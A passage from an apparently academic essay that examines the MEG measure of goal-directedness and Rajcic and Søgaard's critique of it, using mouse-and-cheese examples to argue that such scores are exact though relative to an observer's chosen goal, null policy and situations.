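Their simplest examples are weaker than this general case. They claim that in the grid without cheese, any agent counts as goal-directed towards the cheese. This is mistaken, because every policy there gets a MEG of 0, which means that assuming the goal predicts the behaviour no better than assuming random choice. None of the policies therefore gives any evidence of wanting cheese.

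The example of a stone that craves cheese raises a harder problem than the paper suggests, because the observer has to know which actions the stone can take before she can score its behavior. Like the stone in room A, it gets the maximum score if it lies beside the cheese and she assumes it can either stay or leave. If she lists only what the stone can actually do, it has one action, the uniform policy predicts that action with certainty, and the stone's MEG is 0.

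The objection about how finely to specify a goal still applies even if the empty grid scores zero. Suppose a mouse chooses among four exits, only one of which leads to anything, a piece of cheddar. If it always takes that exit, its MEG is 1.39 whether the goal is getting cheddar, getting cheese or getting food. To separate these goals, the observer has to put a different cheese behind one of the empty exits. The table compares two mice in that maze.

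| Mouse | MEG for cheddar (nats) | MEG for any cheese (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Takes each cheese half the time | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The new maze distinguishes a mouse that wants cheddar from one that will take either cheese. Finding out whether the first mouse wants any cheddar or only mature cheddar would require another maze. An observer can often separate two goals she has stated, if they lead to different behaviour in a situation she can create. But she can't separate all possible goals at once, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no finite set of experiments will identify "the" goal of the mouse.

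The objection about other agents is partly a question of fact. Suppose two mice can each go left for a piece of cheese worth 2 or right for a piece worth 1, and if they go for the same piece, they fight and get nothing. The first mouse always goes right and the second always goes left. If the second mouse would go left whatever the first mouse did, going right is the best the first mouse can do, and its signed MEG is 0.69. If the second mouse watches the first and takes the other piece, the first mouse could have had the better cheese by going left, so going right is its worst policy and its signed MEG is −0.69.

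The recordings are the same in both cases, so a measure based on them alone can't distinguish the two. But an experimenter could tell them apart by sending the first mouse left and seeing what the second one does. This is harder when both mice learn and try to anticipate each other. The observer may then have to assume an equilibrium, as Kenton and colleagues do. But a quantity can have a definite value even when it is infeasible to compute. A perfectly played game of chess has a definite result, for example, though nobody can calculate it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that a failure to measure something isn't evidence that it is absent.

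### Relative to stated references

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "objective" means. If it means that a system has one degree of goal-directedness, whatever goal, null policy and situations an observer chooses, then the examples above count strongly against goal-directedness being objective. But a measure that depends on those choices can still be exact. Once an observer has fixed them, whether the cheese goal predicts a mouse's moves 0.19 nats better than a coin toss doesn't depend on her opinion, and she can be wrong about it. Another observer who makes the same choices and calculates correctly will get the same answer.

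Speed is relative in a similar way. A passenger on a train is still relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both figures are facts. However, a simple rule converts one speed into the other, whereas we can't work out a mouse's MEG for cheddar from its MEG for cheese. People also agree to measure a train's speed against the track, but researchers have no such agreement about null policies, so two published scores may not be comparable even if both are correct.

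Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this kind of reply. They accept that such measures may be useful tools, and ask researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions are suitable. But they reject inferring from a high score that the system has a goal inside it. That inference does need more evidence, and interventions supply some of it. If a mouse still finds the cheese after the experimenter has moved it and reversed the ice, she has better reason to expect the mouse to find it tomorrow than if she had only watched the mouse in a single corridor.

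They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how the systems' behaviour develops. This would show more than a grid does, and nobody would have to name a goal in advance. They acknowledge that a simulation may not resemble the real setting closely enough, and that the ways people use AI systems keep changing. An observer would also still have to make some of the original choices. For example, they suggest looking for features such as persistence, but to say that a system persisted, an observer has to decide what it was persisting at and how soon something without a goal would have stopped.
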